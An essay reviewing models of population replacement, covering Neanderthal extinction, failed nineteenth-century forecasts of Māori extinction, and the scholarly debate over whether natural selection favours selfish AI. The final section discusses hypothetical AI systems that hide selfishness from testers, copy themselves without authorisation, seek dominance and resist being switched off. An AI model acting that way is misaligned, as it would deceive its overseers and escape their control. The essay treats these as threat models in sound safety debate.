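Genetic evidence leaves little doubt that Neanderthals were few. Currie and Meneganzin review three high-quality genomes. The first is from a woman found in Denisova Cave, in the Altai Mountains of Siberia, whose parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In the second, from Chagyrskaya Cave, also in Siberia, 13 per cent of the DNA was identical in both copies, which suggests that this person lived in a group of no more than 60. The third, from Vindija Cave in Croatia, also had low diversity but showed less inbreeding. Estimates of the effective population size, roughly the number of people who contribute children to the next generation, mostly fall between 1,000 and 5,000.

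Vaesen and colleagues tested whether such small numbers could have driven Neanderthals extinct without competition. They took birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers and death rates from a standard table that matches them, so the simulated Neanderthals had no inborn disadvantage. They simulated each person's life with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. Without added handicaps, the population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year.

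Inbreeding alone proved too weak to end it. With the load of harmful recessive mutations that geneticists estimate for modern humans, only populations of 50 ran a risk of extinction within 10,000 years. Allee effects were much stronger. Vaesen and colleagues set the share of women who give birth each year at

E = p₀ · N / (N + A)

where p₀ is the share in a large population, N is the population's size and A is the strength of the Allee effect. They set p₀ at 0.33, which means a birth every three years on average. Populations of 1,000 died out in all ten runs when A was 301. The formula then gives 0.33 × 1,000/1,301, or about 0.25, which means a birth every four years. When A was 200, and the interval about 3.6 years, extinction depended on luck. Average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that Allee effects of a quite ordinary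 size would have been enough.

However, lengthening the interval between births from three years to four removes a quarter of births, and the model leaves death rates unchanged. Hunter-gatherers with intervals of four years or more may persist because fewer of them die young. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* even uses intervals of four to eight years for a population of constant size. The Allee effect must also be much stronger to drive a larger population extinct. For 70,000 people, Vaesen and colleagues put the birth interval that leads to extinction at 3.84 years, which requires an Allee parameter, A, of about 19,000. An effect that strong would leave a population of 1,000 with only a twentieth of its normal births. Nobody has estimated A for Neanderthals.

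The Neanderthals' long survival is a bigger difficulty for this case. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that Neanderthal numbers had been low since about 400,000 years ago. A population with a one-in-ten risk of extinction every 10,000 years has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 360,000 years. Conditions that made extinction likely within 10,000 years would probably have ended the Neanderthals long before modern humans arrived in Europe. Currie and Meneganzin compare them with mountain gorillas, which have survived at very low numbers for thousands of generations.

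Vaesen and colleagues reply that a fatal run of bad luck can take a very long time to occur. They also suggest that modern humans hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups, which made it harder for the groups to exchange mates. This second explanation fits the timing much better, but it depends on modern humans arriving. Neanderthals were then vulnerable because their numbers were small, but they disappeared when they did because modern humans arrived.

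### Small changes in births and deaths

In *Living on the edge* (2019), Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues built the fertility model that produced the 2.7 per cent estimate. They started with 35,000 women in three regions of Europe and let survival, births and migration vary at random from year to year. They then lowered the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20, ran each version 10,000 times, and counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

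| Fall in births to women aged 18 to 20 | Probability of extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | Not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

The smallest fall therefore made extinction about as likely as not, and a quarter of the simulated populations crossed the threshold without any fall. Degioanni and colleagues also set a higher starting birth rate for the eastern region, so the cut there was 19 per cent. Infant deaths mattered more, since lowering infant survival by 0.4 per cent led to extinction in about 10,000 years, and by 1 per cent in almost 6,000.

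Such small changes are enough because the model population begins exactly in balance and cannot recover. A fall from 35,000 to 5,000 over 10,000 years is a loss of only about 0.02 per cent a year. In a real population, the survivors of a decline usually have more land and food each, so births or survival improve, and an improvement of a few hundredths of a per cent would stop the decline. Degioanni and colleagues multiply each year's population by that year's birth and survival rates and make no allowance for crowding. Like the constant-advantage equation, their model assumes that nothing responds to a small difference in rates, so a population with even a slight permanent deficit eventually dies out.

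The fall in fertility also needs a cause. Degioanni and colleagues chose young mothers because their birth rate is among the first to fall when large mammals face poor conditions. Currie and Meneganzin point out that a food shortage could cause that fall, and that either climate or competition with modern humans could cause the shortage.

### Absorption by interbreeding

In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, repeated small waves of modern humans dilute the Neanderthals' genes. If each wave makes up a fraction χ of a Neanderthal community, it multiplies the Neanderthal share of any gene by 1 − χ, so after j waves that share is (1 − χ)ʲ. Population geneticists use the same formula for an island that receives migrants from a continent.

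The calculation stops when 99 per cent of people carry two modern human copies of a gene, which leaves a Neanderthal share of about 0.5 per cent. If modern humans make up 5 per cent of the community in each wave and one wave arrives every century, reaching that point takes about 10,300 years. For waves 50 to 150 years apart, it takes 10,000 to 30,000 years if modern humans make up between 0.8 and 8 per cent of the community in each wave.

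Each wave is small, but together the arrivals number about five times the size of the community. Because the community stays the same size, every arrival replaces someone already there. The model therefore combines interbreeding with a great deal of displacement.

Dilution also implies that the last Neanderthals were heavily mixed, but the available genomes suggest they were not. The Neanderthal from Vindija, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had about 2 per cent modern human ancestry, less than a Neanderthal who lived in the Altai some 80,000 years earlier. In the example with 5 per cent waves, the first wave would take a community past 2 per cent. *A simple analytical model* explains Vindija as an isolated community that few or no migrants reached. That is possible, but a late Neanderthal with mostly modern human ancestry would be much better evidence for dilution.

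The DNA of later Europeans suggests that successful interbreeding was rare. In *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of hunter-gatherers and then farmers across the continent, and compared the results with 715 ancient genomes. Neanderthal ancestry averaged 2.42 per cent in hunter-gatherers and 2.08 per cent in early farmers, and rose from southeast to northwest. The simulations fitted best when about 0.6 per cent of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans produced fertile offspring (likely range 0.4 to 0.8 per cent). In *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans*, Neves and Serva (2012) best reproduced the Neanderthal DNA of living people when the two groups exchanged one pair of individuals every 77 generations, although considerably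 more frequent exchange remained plausible.

The 0.6 per cent figure is uncertain. Currie and Meneganzin report that four of six early modern humans from the period of overlap in Eurasia had recent Neanderthal ancestors. Tsoupas and colleagues start their simulation after natural selection had removed many harmful Neanderthal variants, so they probably underestimate the earliest mixing. Neanderthal ancestry may have been as high as 6 to 10 per cent in the first few generations.

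If modern humans had absorbed every Neanderthal while outnumbering them ten to one, the combined population would have started with about 9 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. That is within the possible range for early Neanderthal ancestry, so the 2 per cent in later people does not rule out complete absorption. Whether it happened depends on the relative size of the two populations, which Tsoupas and colleagues could not estimate reliably. They allowed for 2 to 10 modern humans per Neanderthal, and the genomes narrowed that range only to between 2.3 and 9.7. For now, the Vindija genome and the low rate of successful mixing favour limited interbreeding over complete absorption.

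### Demography as a separate cause

Kolodny and Feldman argue that researchers should prefer a neutral explanation from the start because it is simpler, and Vaesen and colleagues offer theirs as a null hypothesis that must be rejected before a rival explanation is accepted. Currie and Meneganzin disagree that neutral explanations deserve this priority. A null hypothesis in an experiment attributes a result to noise, whereas these models attribute it to a specific cause. An explanation through migration is also not obviously simpler than one through climate or competition, since researchers have good reason to think all three were at work.

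Currie and Meneganzin's larger claim is that demography was never a separate cause. They draw an analogy with the 14th-century plague, which spread quickly because Europeans lived close together in the towns they had built. It would be a mistake to list crowding and towns as rival causes, because the towns caused the crowding. In the same way, small groups, low fertility and steady migration each had causes in the environment or in competition. They allow one exception, a run of pure bad luck.

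Currie and Meneganzin apply the argument to a survey that Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt published in 2021. Specialists scored possible causes of the extinction from 0 to 6, and the averages were 3.41 for demography, 3.08 for the environment and 2.40 for competition. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt concluded that most researchers regard demography as the principal cause. But one demographic item, population size, scored 4.44. Currie and Meneganzin calculate that without it the average for demography falls to 2.96, below the environment. The item is also ambiguous, because an extinction is a fall in population size to zero, so some respondents may have described the event instead of explaining it.

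The grouping also lowers competition's score. Respondents rated modern humans' social advantages at 3.19, higher than inbreeding or Allee effects, but rated physical advantages at only 1.51. These averages reflect how the survey grouped its items more than any consensus.

Currie and Meneganzin are right that a model of migration or small numbers leaves the causes of both unexplained, but this does not refute the narrower result that Neanderthals could have disappeared even if they were as capable as modern humans. This requires that newcomers kept arriving, that there was little or no movement the other way, and that Europe had few enough groups for chance to produce the disappearance in time. The disappearance alone is therefore not enough to infer that modern humans had an advantage. Those who favour that explanation can still cite the lack of Neanderthals in Africa, and the fact that a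 population which had been small for hundreds of thousands of years vanished within a few thousand years of meeting modern humans in Europe. The second fact shows that the newcomers mattered, but it is as consistent with crowding, isolation and steady immigration as with superior skill.

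## The case that displaced peoples shaped the outcome

Models of the Neanderthals explain a disappearance that has already happened, whereas nineteenth-century officials and scientists forecast the disappearance of peoples who were still alive. Their forecasts can be checked against later censuses. The Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, are a good case because one official published both his figures and the rate he projected.

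### Fenton's projection

In *Observations on the State of the Aboriginal Inhabitants of New Zealand* (1859), the colonial official F. D. Fenton put the Māori population at 56,049. There was no earlier official count, so he took his rate of decline from several Waikato tribes whose members missionaries had listed by name in 1844. Those tribes had shrunk from 1,699 people to 1,369, a loss of 19.42 per cent in 14 years. He applied that rate to the whole country and projected that the Māori population would fall to 12,364 by 1956.

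The sampled tribes made up only 2.4 per cent of the national total, and conditions elsewhere varied. One of Fenton's informants in Taranaki reported a fall from more than 900 people to 588 in 11 years, while another in the Bay of Islands had seen an increase. The decline was also less entrenched than the projection suggests. After allowing for children who were born and died between the two lists, Fenton estimated about 4.5 deaths and three births a year per hundred people. If deaths had fallen by a third and births had stayed the same, the decline would have stopped.

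The geologist Ferdinand von Hochstetter extended the projection and concluded that the Māori would have died out by about 2000, as the New Zealand Herald's *The Maori Race* (1941) recounts. But at Fenton's rate, applied as a constant percentage loss, about 6,300 Māori would still have been alive in 2000, and their number would not have fallen to one until about 2570. Hochstetter also expected the European population to reach half a million in 2000, a figure it passed in the 1880s.

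The table compares Fenton's projections with later counts and estimates from the New Zealand Herald and two works by the Māori doctor Te Rangi Hiroa (Peter Buck): his early thesis, *Medicine Amongst the Maoris, in Ancient and Modern Times*, and his 1924 paper, *The Passing of the Maori*.

| Year of projection | Projected Māori population | Later count or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 45,164 | 45,470 (1874) |
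| 1886 | 36,393 | 41,969 (1886) |
| 1900 | 29,326 | 43,101 (1901) |
| 1914 | 23,631 | 49,776 (1916) |
| 1942 | 15,344 | over 90,000 (1940) |

The close match in the first row may be luck. The figure for 1871 was about 37,500, and no population could grow by a fifth in three years through births alone, so at least one of the two numbers is badly wrong. The recorded population reached its low of 39,854 in 1896 and then rose. *'Improving' the Māori* (Riddell, 2000) reports that 524,031 people described themselves as Māori or of Māori descent by 1996. In the 2023 census, 887,493 people, about 18 per cent of the country, gave Māori as an ethnicity.

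### The idea of a dying race

Fenton wrote that Māori numbers would keep falling until someone discovered and removed the causes, and Simon Chapple notes that the stated aim of the 1858 census was to prompt a search for causes and remedies. Fenton also rejected the theory that Indigenous peoples must fade away wherever Europeans settle. He argued that the Māori decline had begun before organised colonisation and was slower than average at Rangiaowhia, where most of Waikato's Europeans lived. But he also feared that such a weakened population would decline faster and faster, and *Images of Colonisation*, a history of these forecasts, says he believed that a law of nature limits the life of every species.

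Later writers often dropped the condition. In 1881 the physician A. K. Newman told the Wellington Philosophical Society that the Māori were "being supplanted by a superior race" and that their disappearance was hardly a matter for regret. He argued partly from the fact that Māori men greatly outnumbered women. But Te Rangi Hiroa calculated from the figures Newman cited that there were 766 females for every thousand males in Fenton's count and 809 in 1881, so the imbalance was already shrinking. In 1884 the naturalist Walter Buller predicted that only a remnant of the Māori would be left in 25 years. He put their number at 30,000, and 25 years later it was over 48,000.

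Buller supported his forecast with what he said was a Māori proverb, that the Māori would vanish before Europeans just as the native rat had vanished before the European rat. *Images of Colonisation* reports no record of any particular Māori person saying this. The native rat had not vanished, since naturalists identified specimens in the 1890s.

Archdeacon Walsh kept defending the forecast after the Māori census counts had begun to rise. In 1907 he attributed the increase to better counting, which was a fair objection because earlier officials had not gone from house to house as they did in 1906. He then predicted that the next census would show a decline, but it recorded 2,113 more people. Better counting also does not easily explain why the share of Māori under 15 rose from 34 to 41 per cent between 1891 and 1916. Te Rangi Hiroa answered Walsh in 1922, calling the Māori race "a good healthy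 corpse" in reply to the archdeacon's description of it as "potentially dead".

The forecasts also influenced how colonists treated the Māori. In 1851 the politician Isaac Featherston argued against giving them political rights because, he said, they would be extinct before they were ready to use them. Patrick Brantlinger's *Dark Vanishings* (2003), a history of the "dying race" idea across the British Empire and the United States, treats such forecasts as partly self-fulfilling. Settlers who believed a people was doomed could take its land without feeling responsible for its fate, and governments had less reason to spend money on keeping it alive. James Carroll, a Māori member of parliament, called the idea a "mistaken theory" in the 1890s, but few colonists listened.

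### Why the Māori population recovered

Fenton's projection could hold only if birth and death rates stayed as they were in the 1840s and 1850s. Te Rangi Hiroa thought the first great change was the end of the wars that Māori tribes fought with European muskets. Walsh had estimated that these wars killed half the population. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, put the toll much lower, at perhaps 700 of the 4,000 Māori deaths a year between 1810 and 1840. The wars were also over by about 1840, more than half a century before the population stopped falling, so peace alone cannot explain the recovery.

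Immunity fits the timing better. When measles or influenza reaches a population that has never been exposed to it, people of all ages fall ill at once, and few are well enough to nurse the sick or gather food. Once measles is established, most adults are immune and it mainly affects children. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, lists growing immunity among the reasons for the recovery. People acquire this immunity by surviving an infection rather than by inheriting resistance.

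Medical work probably helped to sustain the Māori population's recovery, but it came slightly too late to have begun it. The government set up Māori health councils under a law of 1900 and appointed Māui Pōmare, a Māori doctor, as a health officer in 1901, when the recorded population was already rising. Te Rangi Hiroa describes village committees that enforced sanitary rules, nurses who worked in Māori districts and more than 2,000 inoculations against typhoid. Māori ran much of this work themselves, and some had to overcome strong opposition in their own communities to measures as simple as ventilating a meeting house.

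Births then helped turn recovery into rapid growth. Māori fertility stayed high for most of the twentieth century and fell steeply only from the early 1970s. At its low point in the mid-1980s, it was 2.14 children per woman. Te Ara reports that, unlike the European rate, it has never been below replacement level.

### Mixed descent and who counts

The forecasters also treated Māori and Europeans as two populations that would not mix. According to a newspaper report headed *The Passing of the Maori*, Pōmare told the 1907 meeting that the Māori would be absorbed instead of dying out, and that nearly 80 per cent of those in the South Island already had some European ancestry. Te Rangi Hiroa later obtained records for 4,039 pupils at schools for Māori children, which showed that half the pupils had European ancestors.

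Whether marriages like these reduce or enlarge a population depends on who counts as a member. New Zealand officials once counted people of half-Māori descent as Māori or European according to how they lived. Modern figures rely on how people describe themselves, so the thirteenfold rise between 1896 and 1996 partly reflects a broader definition. The recovery does not depend on that change, because the population had already more than doubled by 1940 under the older rules.

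The Native American population of the United States followed a similar course, but changes in counting matter more there. Estimates of the population before European contact run from under two million to several times that. The census count fell to about 237,000 in 1900. In 2020, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 9.7 million gave it alone or with another. The larger figure was 5.2 million in 2010, and births cannot account for an 86 per cent increase in a decade. Since 1960 people have increasingly chosen their own race on the form, since 2000 they have been able to choose more than one, and for 2020 the Census Bureau changed how it asked the question and coded the answers. The population has recovered since 1900, but dividing the 2020 count by the 1900 count does not reliably measure by how much.

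### Whether epidemics would have been enough

In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), the historian Alfred Crosby argued that Europeans took over distant temperate lands because they brought their crops, weeds, livestock and diseases with them. In North America, Australia and New Zealand, new diseases killed large numbers of residents, and European farming thrived in the climate. Military power does not explain why Europeans became the majority in these places, since they also conquered India and much of tropical Africa but never became the majority there. New Zealand was one of Crosby's main examples, and Pool and Kukutai's estimates support his view that disease was the chief cause of death there before 1840.

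*Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, challenges the idea that collapse followed automatically once a disease arrived. It accepts that epidemics killed enormous numbers of Native Americans, but argues that war, slavery, forced labour, hunger and removal made people more likely to catch diseases and die from them, and then prevented the survivors from rebuilding. Kelton's earlier book, *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007), links the spread of smallpox across the American Southeast in the 1690s to the English trade in Indigenous captives.

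Most of the disagreement is about what happened between epidemics. If an epidemic kills 30 per cent of a population and the survivors then increase by 1 per cent a year, the population recovers in about 36 years. If an equally deadly epidemic arrives every 25 years, the population must grow by about 1.4 per cent a year between epidemics just to stay level. A people with secure land and food might manage that, but refugees probably could not. Even if Crosby is right that disease did most of the killing, his critics can therefore be right that disease alone does not explain why numbers stayed low for so long.

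Evidence from New Zealand supports the critics on this point. One of Fenton's informants, Charles Heaphy, reported that smallpox had never reached the country and that measles had been no worse among Māori than among Europeans. He identified lung disease as the chief cause of death and thought scrofula, a form of tuberculosis, was especially deadly. Tuberculosis spreads most easily among poor and crowded people, so its toll depends heavily on living conditions. The demographer Ian Pool told Scoop, a New Zealand news site, that Māori did well in business until about 1850, supplying food to both New Zealand and Australia. By the end of the century they had lost so much land, through confiscation and the Native Land Court, that they were trapped in poverty. In Te Ara, Pool and Kukutai report that child mortality rose after Māori lost land.

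Rangiaowhia, where Fenton had found the slower decline, was a wheat-growing district. Colonial forces attacked it in 1864, and the government confiscated land across the Waikato.

### Indigenous control of North America

Pekka Hämäläinen and other historians dispute another assumption, that Europeans controlled a region as soon as they claimed it. In *Indigenous Continent* (2022), he argues that Native nations held most of North America until well into the nineteenth century, whatever colonial maps showed. His earlier book *The Comanche Empire* (2008) describes a people who dominated the southern plains from the mid-eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. The Comanches built their power on horses and trade, and Spanish and Mexican officials often had to bargain with them or pay for peace. Kathleen DuVal's *The Native Ground* (2006) finds that Native peoples in the Arkansas Valley also set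 the terms on which Europeans could stay.

This history is hard to reconcile with a constant advantage for the newcomers. For generations they had little or no advantage in some places, and in others they lost ground. A model fitted only to the first and last dates would average over this variation and make the replacement look steady.

However, a people can be powerful for a century and still be defeated within a few decades. The Comanches numbered perhaps 20,000 in the 1840s. After epidemics, drought, war and the destruction of the bison herds, fewer than 2,000 were left when the last independent bands surrendered in 1875. Hämäläinen's evidence shows that Indigenous peoples determined when and how colonisation advanced across much of the continent, but it is weaker evidence that they could have stopped it.

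### The growth of the settler population

In *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), the historian James Belich argues that Indigenous peoples could often cope with European colonisation until the nineteenth century, when steamships, credit and publicity allowed huge numbers of settlers to arrive in a few years. In New Zealand, according to NZHistory, the non-Māori population surged with the gold rushes of the early 1860s and again with assisted immigration in the 1870s.

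newzealandwars.co.nz's *Māori Population Decline* gives 2,000 Europeans and 90,000 to 100,000 Māori in 1840, and equal numbers by 1859. Te Rangi Hiroa counts 14.9 Europeans for every Māori in 1891 and 23.6 in 1921. The New Zealand Herald reports that the Māori population grew by 29.3 per cent between 1926 and 1936, and the European by 10.9 per cent. Together these figures give the Europeans' advantage, s, in each period. It includes immigration as well as births and deaths.

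| Period | European advantage per year |
|---|---|
| 1840 to 1859 | 0.20 |
| 1859 to 1891 | 0.08 |
| 1891 to 1921 | 0.015 |
| 1926 to 1936 | −0.015 |

If the first of these rates had continued, there would have been about 240,000 Europeans for every Māori in 1921. Instead, Europeans' growth advantage shrank as immigration slowed and the Māori population recovered. Māori numbers grew from 1901 to 1921, although their share of the population fell, and by the 1930s the Māori population was growing faster than the European population.

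The figures also show that population decline contributed little to Māori losing their majority. Between 1858 and 1921 the Māori population fell by only 6 per cent, while the European population grew to about 1.2 million. Without that fall, Māori would have made up 4.4 per cent of the population in 1921 instead of 4.1 per cent. Even if their population had stayed at 100,000 since 1840, their share would have been less than 8 per cent. Although better health could save Māori from extinction, it could not have preserved their majority while settlers were arriving at that rate.

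### Losing land while numbers recover

Patrick Wolfe's essay *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) explains why survival may not end displacement. Settlers mainly want land, he argues, so they have a lasting interest in removing the people who own it. They can kill or expel the owners, but they can also divide tribal land into private plots or define membership so narrowly that intermarriage reduces the number of people with a claim. Wolfe calls invasion "a structure not an event" because these pressures continue long after the fighting stops.

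From 1887 the US federal government divided much reservation land into individual plots and opened the rest to settlers. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Yet the census count of Native Americans rose from about 237,000 in 1900 to more than 330,000 in 1930. In New Zealand, Māori held nearly all the land in 1840, and Māori freehold land now covers about 5 per cent of the country.

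Wolfe's concept is difficult to test because if killing, expulsion and assimilation all count as elimination, almost any outcome fits. But the record on land supports his main point. The extinction forecasts failed because death rates fell and people of mixed descent continued to belong to their communities. Neither change stopped settlers from arriving or returned the land they had taken.

Still, how much land a community kept could depend partly on what its members did. Te Rangi Hiroa describes how Ngāti Porou, a tribe on the east coast of the North Island, learned sheep farming, worked their own land and refused to open it to large-scale European settlement. In 1921 their district had one of the densest Māori populations in the country. Luck had also helped, because the district's roads were so bad that early land buyers had gone elsewhere.

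## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

Predictions that machines will supplant people are about as old as the forecasts of Māori extinction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) trace them to the novelist Samuel Butler. He wrote in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines would hold supremacy over the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich were responding to a modern version of the idea by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

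Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons from five premises:

1. AI systems will differ in their goals, abilities and restraints.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already works.
3. Some kinds of system will spread faster than others.
4. Companies and armies will adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals. That will often mean systems that gain power, deceive people or obey weaker limits, and anyone who refuses to use them will lose out.
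5. Once AI systems help to design their successors, people will have little influence over which kinds spread.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people may lose control of their future.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin named variation, inheritance and unequal spread as the conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions, so software that takes over a clerk's job often counts as selfish. In his example, one company tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law", while a more careful company forbids its AI to break the law at all. The first AI has more options, so it will generally outperform the second. Hendrycks calls this scenario speculative and accepts that global coordination could end the competition it depends on.

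### Where the argument resembles a replacement model

Lewontin's conditions concern competition among AI systems, and the winners need not replace people. One breed of dog can displace another without changing the number of dog owners. Hendrycks therefore also needs the assumption that AIs have a lasting advantage over people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes this assumption when it restates his argument, saying that AIs will "simply be more fit than humans".

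Other parts of the argument also match the constant-advantage equation. People are passive in the later stages because they have handed over decisions they cannot take back. All companies compete in what amounts to one well-mixed market, so a company that resists has no separate market in which to survive. Hendrycks does allow for outside intervention, however, and discusses regulation and other remedies at length.

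It is less clear what the share p would measure. People and AI systems don't reproduce in comparable units, so comparing their numbers would mean little. The share could instead be the fraction of jobs, spending or decisions that AI systems handle. A rise in that fraction would be displacement, but the fraction could reach 100 per cent while the human population grew.

### Cowen's call for a model

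In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments alone. He asked for an explicit model that allowed for human choice, since people, at least in the early days, adopt and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted the model to include contracts that tie an AI system's reward to its results, like those employers use with workers. Such a contract might get the best possible work from a system that is indifferent to risk. A system that avoids risk would do too little, but if it did nothing at all, people would stop investing in it.

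Hendrycks's paper contains a partial answer, which is that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. Contracts have a similar weakness, because an owner can pay only for results that somebody can check. Cowen also limits both points to the early period, whereas Hendrycks worries mainly about what happens later.

Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

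Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z could be how selfish a system is, w the number of successors it leaves, and Δz the difference in selfishness between a system and its successors. A bar and E both mark an average across all systems. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive only if more selfish systems tend to leave more successors. Developers make the covariance negative when they discard selfish systems, and make the other term negative when they retrain those systems to be less selfish. Lewontin's conditions do not determine the sign of either term, so the equation is equally compatible with Cowen's expectation and Hendrycks's.

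In a simple model, whether selection favours unrestrained AI systems depends on how much more companies copy them than restrained ones and how many they withdraw after testing. Suppose that in each generation companies copy unrestrained systems 5 per cent more, but withdraw a fraction d of them after testing. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained systems changes by a factor of 1.05(1 − d) per generation, so it falls if companies withdraw more than about 4.8 per cent of the unrestrained systems. If companies copied unrestrained systems 50 per cent more, they would have to withdraw more than a third of them for the ratio to fall.

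With no testing, a 5 per cent gain takes the unrestrained systems from 1 to 99 per cent of the total in about 188 generations. That is nearly two centuries if developers release one generation a year, but about three hours if systems copy themselves every minute. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become that short. The danger in his argument therefore depends as much on the pace of copying as on the size of the advantage, and people set that pace as long as they control the copying.

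More formal work has begun to appear in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. *Serious Games* (2026) explores how 13 established models from the field might apply to people and AI. But a survey of possible models does not show which one fits, and the result depends largely on which model is chosen.

### Breeding and blind selection

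Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have made most dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, usually produces selfishness. Under domestication, people make that choice, so the result depends on what they want.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between these two processes. He uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness, which follows only from blind selection. In their view AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild against other language models.

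A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim only that such a system would have the traits its breeders wanted.

They also doubt that competition between companies must make products more dangerous. Airlines became much safer while competing for passengers, and settlements over the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected operators to neglect safety. But regulators and courts helped produce both results, so these cases are better evidence that outside rules improve safety than that competition alone does. Airline passengers also have a direct interest in safety, whereas the buyer of an AI system may profit while someone else bears the harm.

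The hardest case for Boudry and Friederich is a system that understands how people test it and hides its selfishness. They reply that this case assumes the system is already selfish, whereas Hendrycks set out to explain how a selfish system would arise. For natural selection to produce such a system, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

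How likely that is again depends on the pace of copying. Suppose that companies copy unrestrained systems 5 per cent more than restrained ones, and that in each generation testers catch 10 per cent of the openly unrestrained systems but only 2 per cent of those that hide their lack of restraint. The open ones then decline, while the hidden ones spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 320 generations. Developers have almost 27 years to notice if they release a generation every month, but less than six hours if systems copy themselves every minute.

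AI systems may not change so gradually, however. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers often replace whole systems at once and borrow freely from rivals. This weakens the analogy with natural selection, but it also means a hidden flaw in a popular system could reach all its users in a single release.

### How AI could become feral

A domesticated animal becomes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would similarly become feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Blind selection could then begin if the copies varied and passed on their differences. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off.

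If humans lost control of AI, blind selection would not necessarily follow, because an intelligent system might plan its own successors. Boudry and Friederich think such planning makes evolved selfishness less likely, but it would not restore human control. They dispute one route by which AI systems might become selfish and do not rule out other dangers.

The co-authors disagree about those other dangers. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about the paper, Boudry (2025) describes a "somewhat competitive collaboration" in which Friederich was much more worried about AI than Boudry was. By Boudry's account, Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish but still fears other catastrophes, while Boudry takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he did before reading Hendrycks.

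### Whether breeders can stay in control

In 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, drew almost the same distinction but reached a more alarming conclusion. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, said in a statement that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete. In the same statement, Szathmáry warned that AI may otherwise replace people or at least dominate them.

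In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that AI is much further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. One of Boudry's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that repeatedly rewrites programming agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry counts it as breeding because its designers chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents leave successors.

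Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may affect it. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But the comparison is weak because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program knows nothing about how people trained it or how it affects the world. They also report that many people expect developers to build systems with such knowledge because it makes them more powerful.

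Another objection is that no single breeder controls models with open weights, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Boudry replies that countless farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and that people with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type. This is a good reason to doubt that every lineage will develop in the same direction. But a variety of aims gives little protection against one careless or malicious person who releases a system that copies itself, and Boudry thinks somebody will eventually release one.

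In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong. Testers can observe only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare failures. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Over 100 million uses, it would occur about a thousand times. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accept that this ability did not come from evolution.

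Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that testers may see only outward behaviour, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. However, a developer can distribute a mistake worldwide, whereas a breeder's mistake affected only one litter at first. Boudry also denies that present systems deceive people in the biological sense, because a deployed model does not leave more successors by fooling its users. Hendrycks's argument would require deception to lead to more copying, which Müller and colleagues do not demonstrate in their reply.

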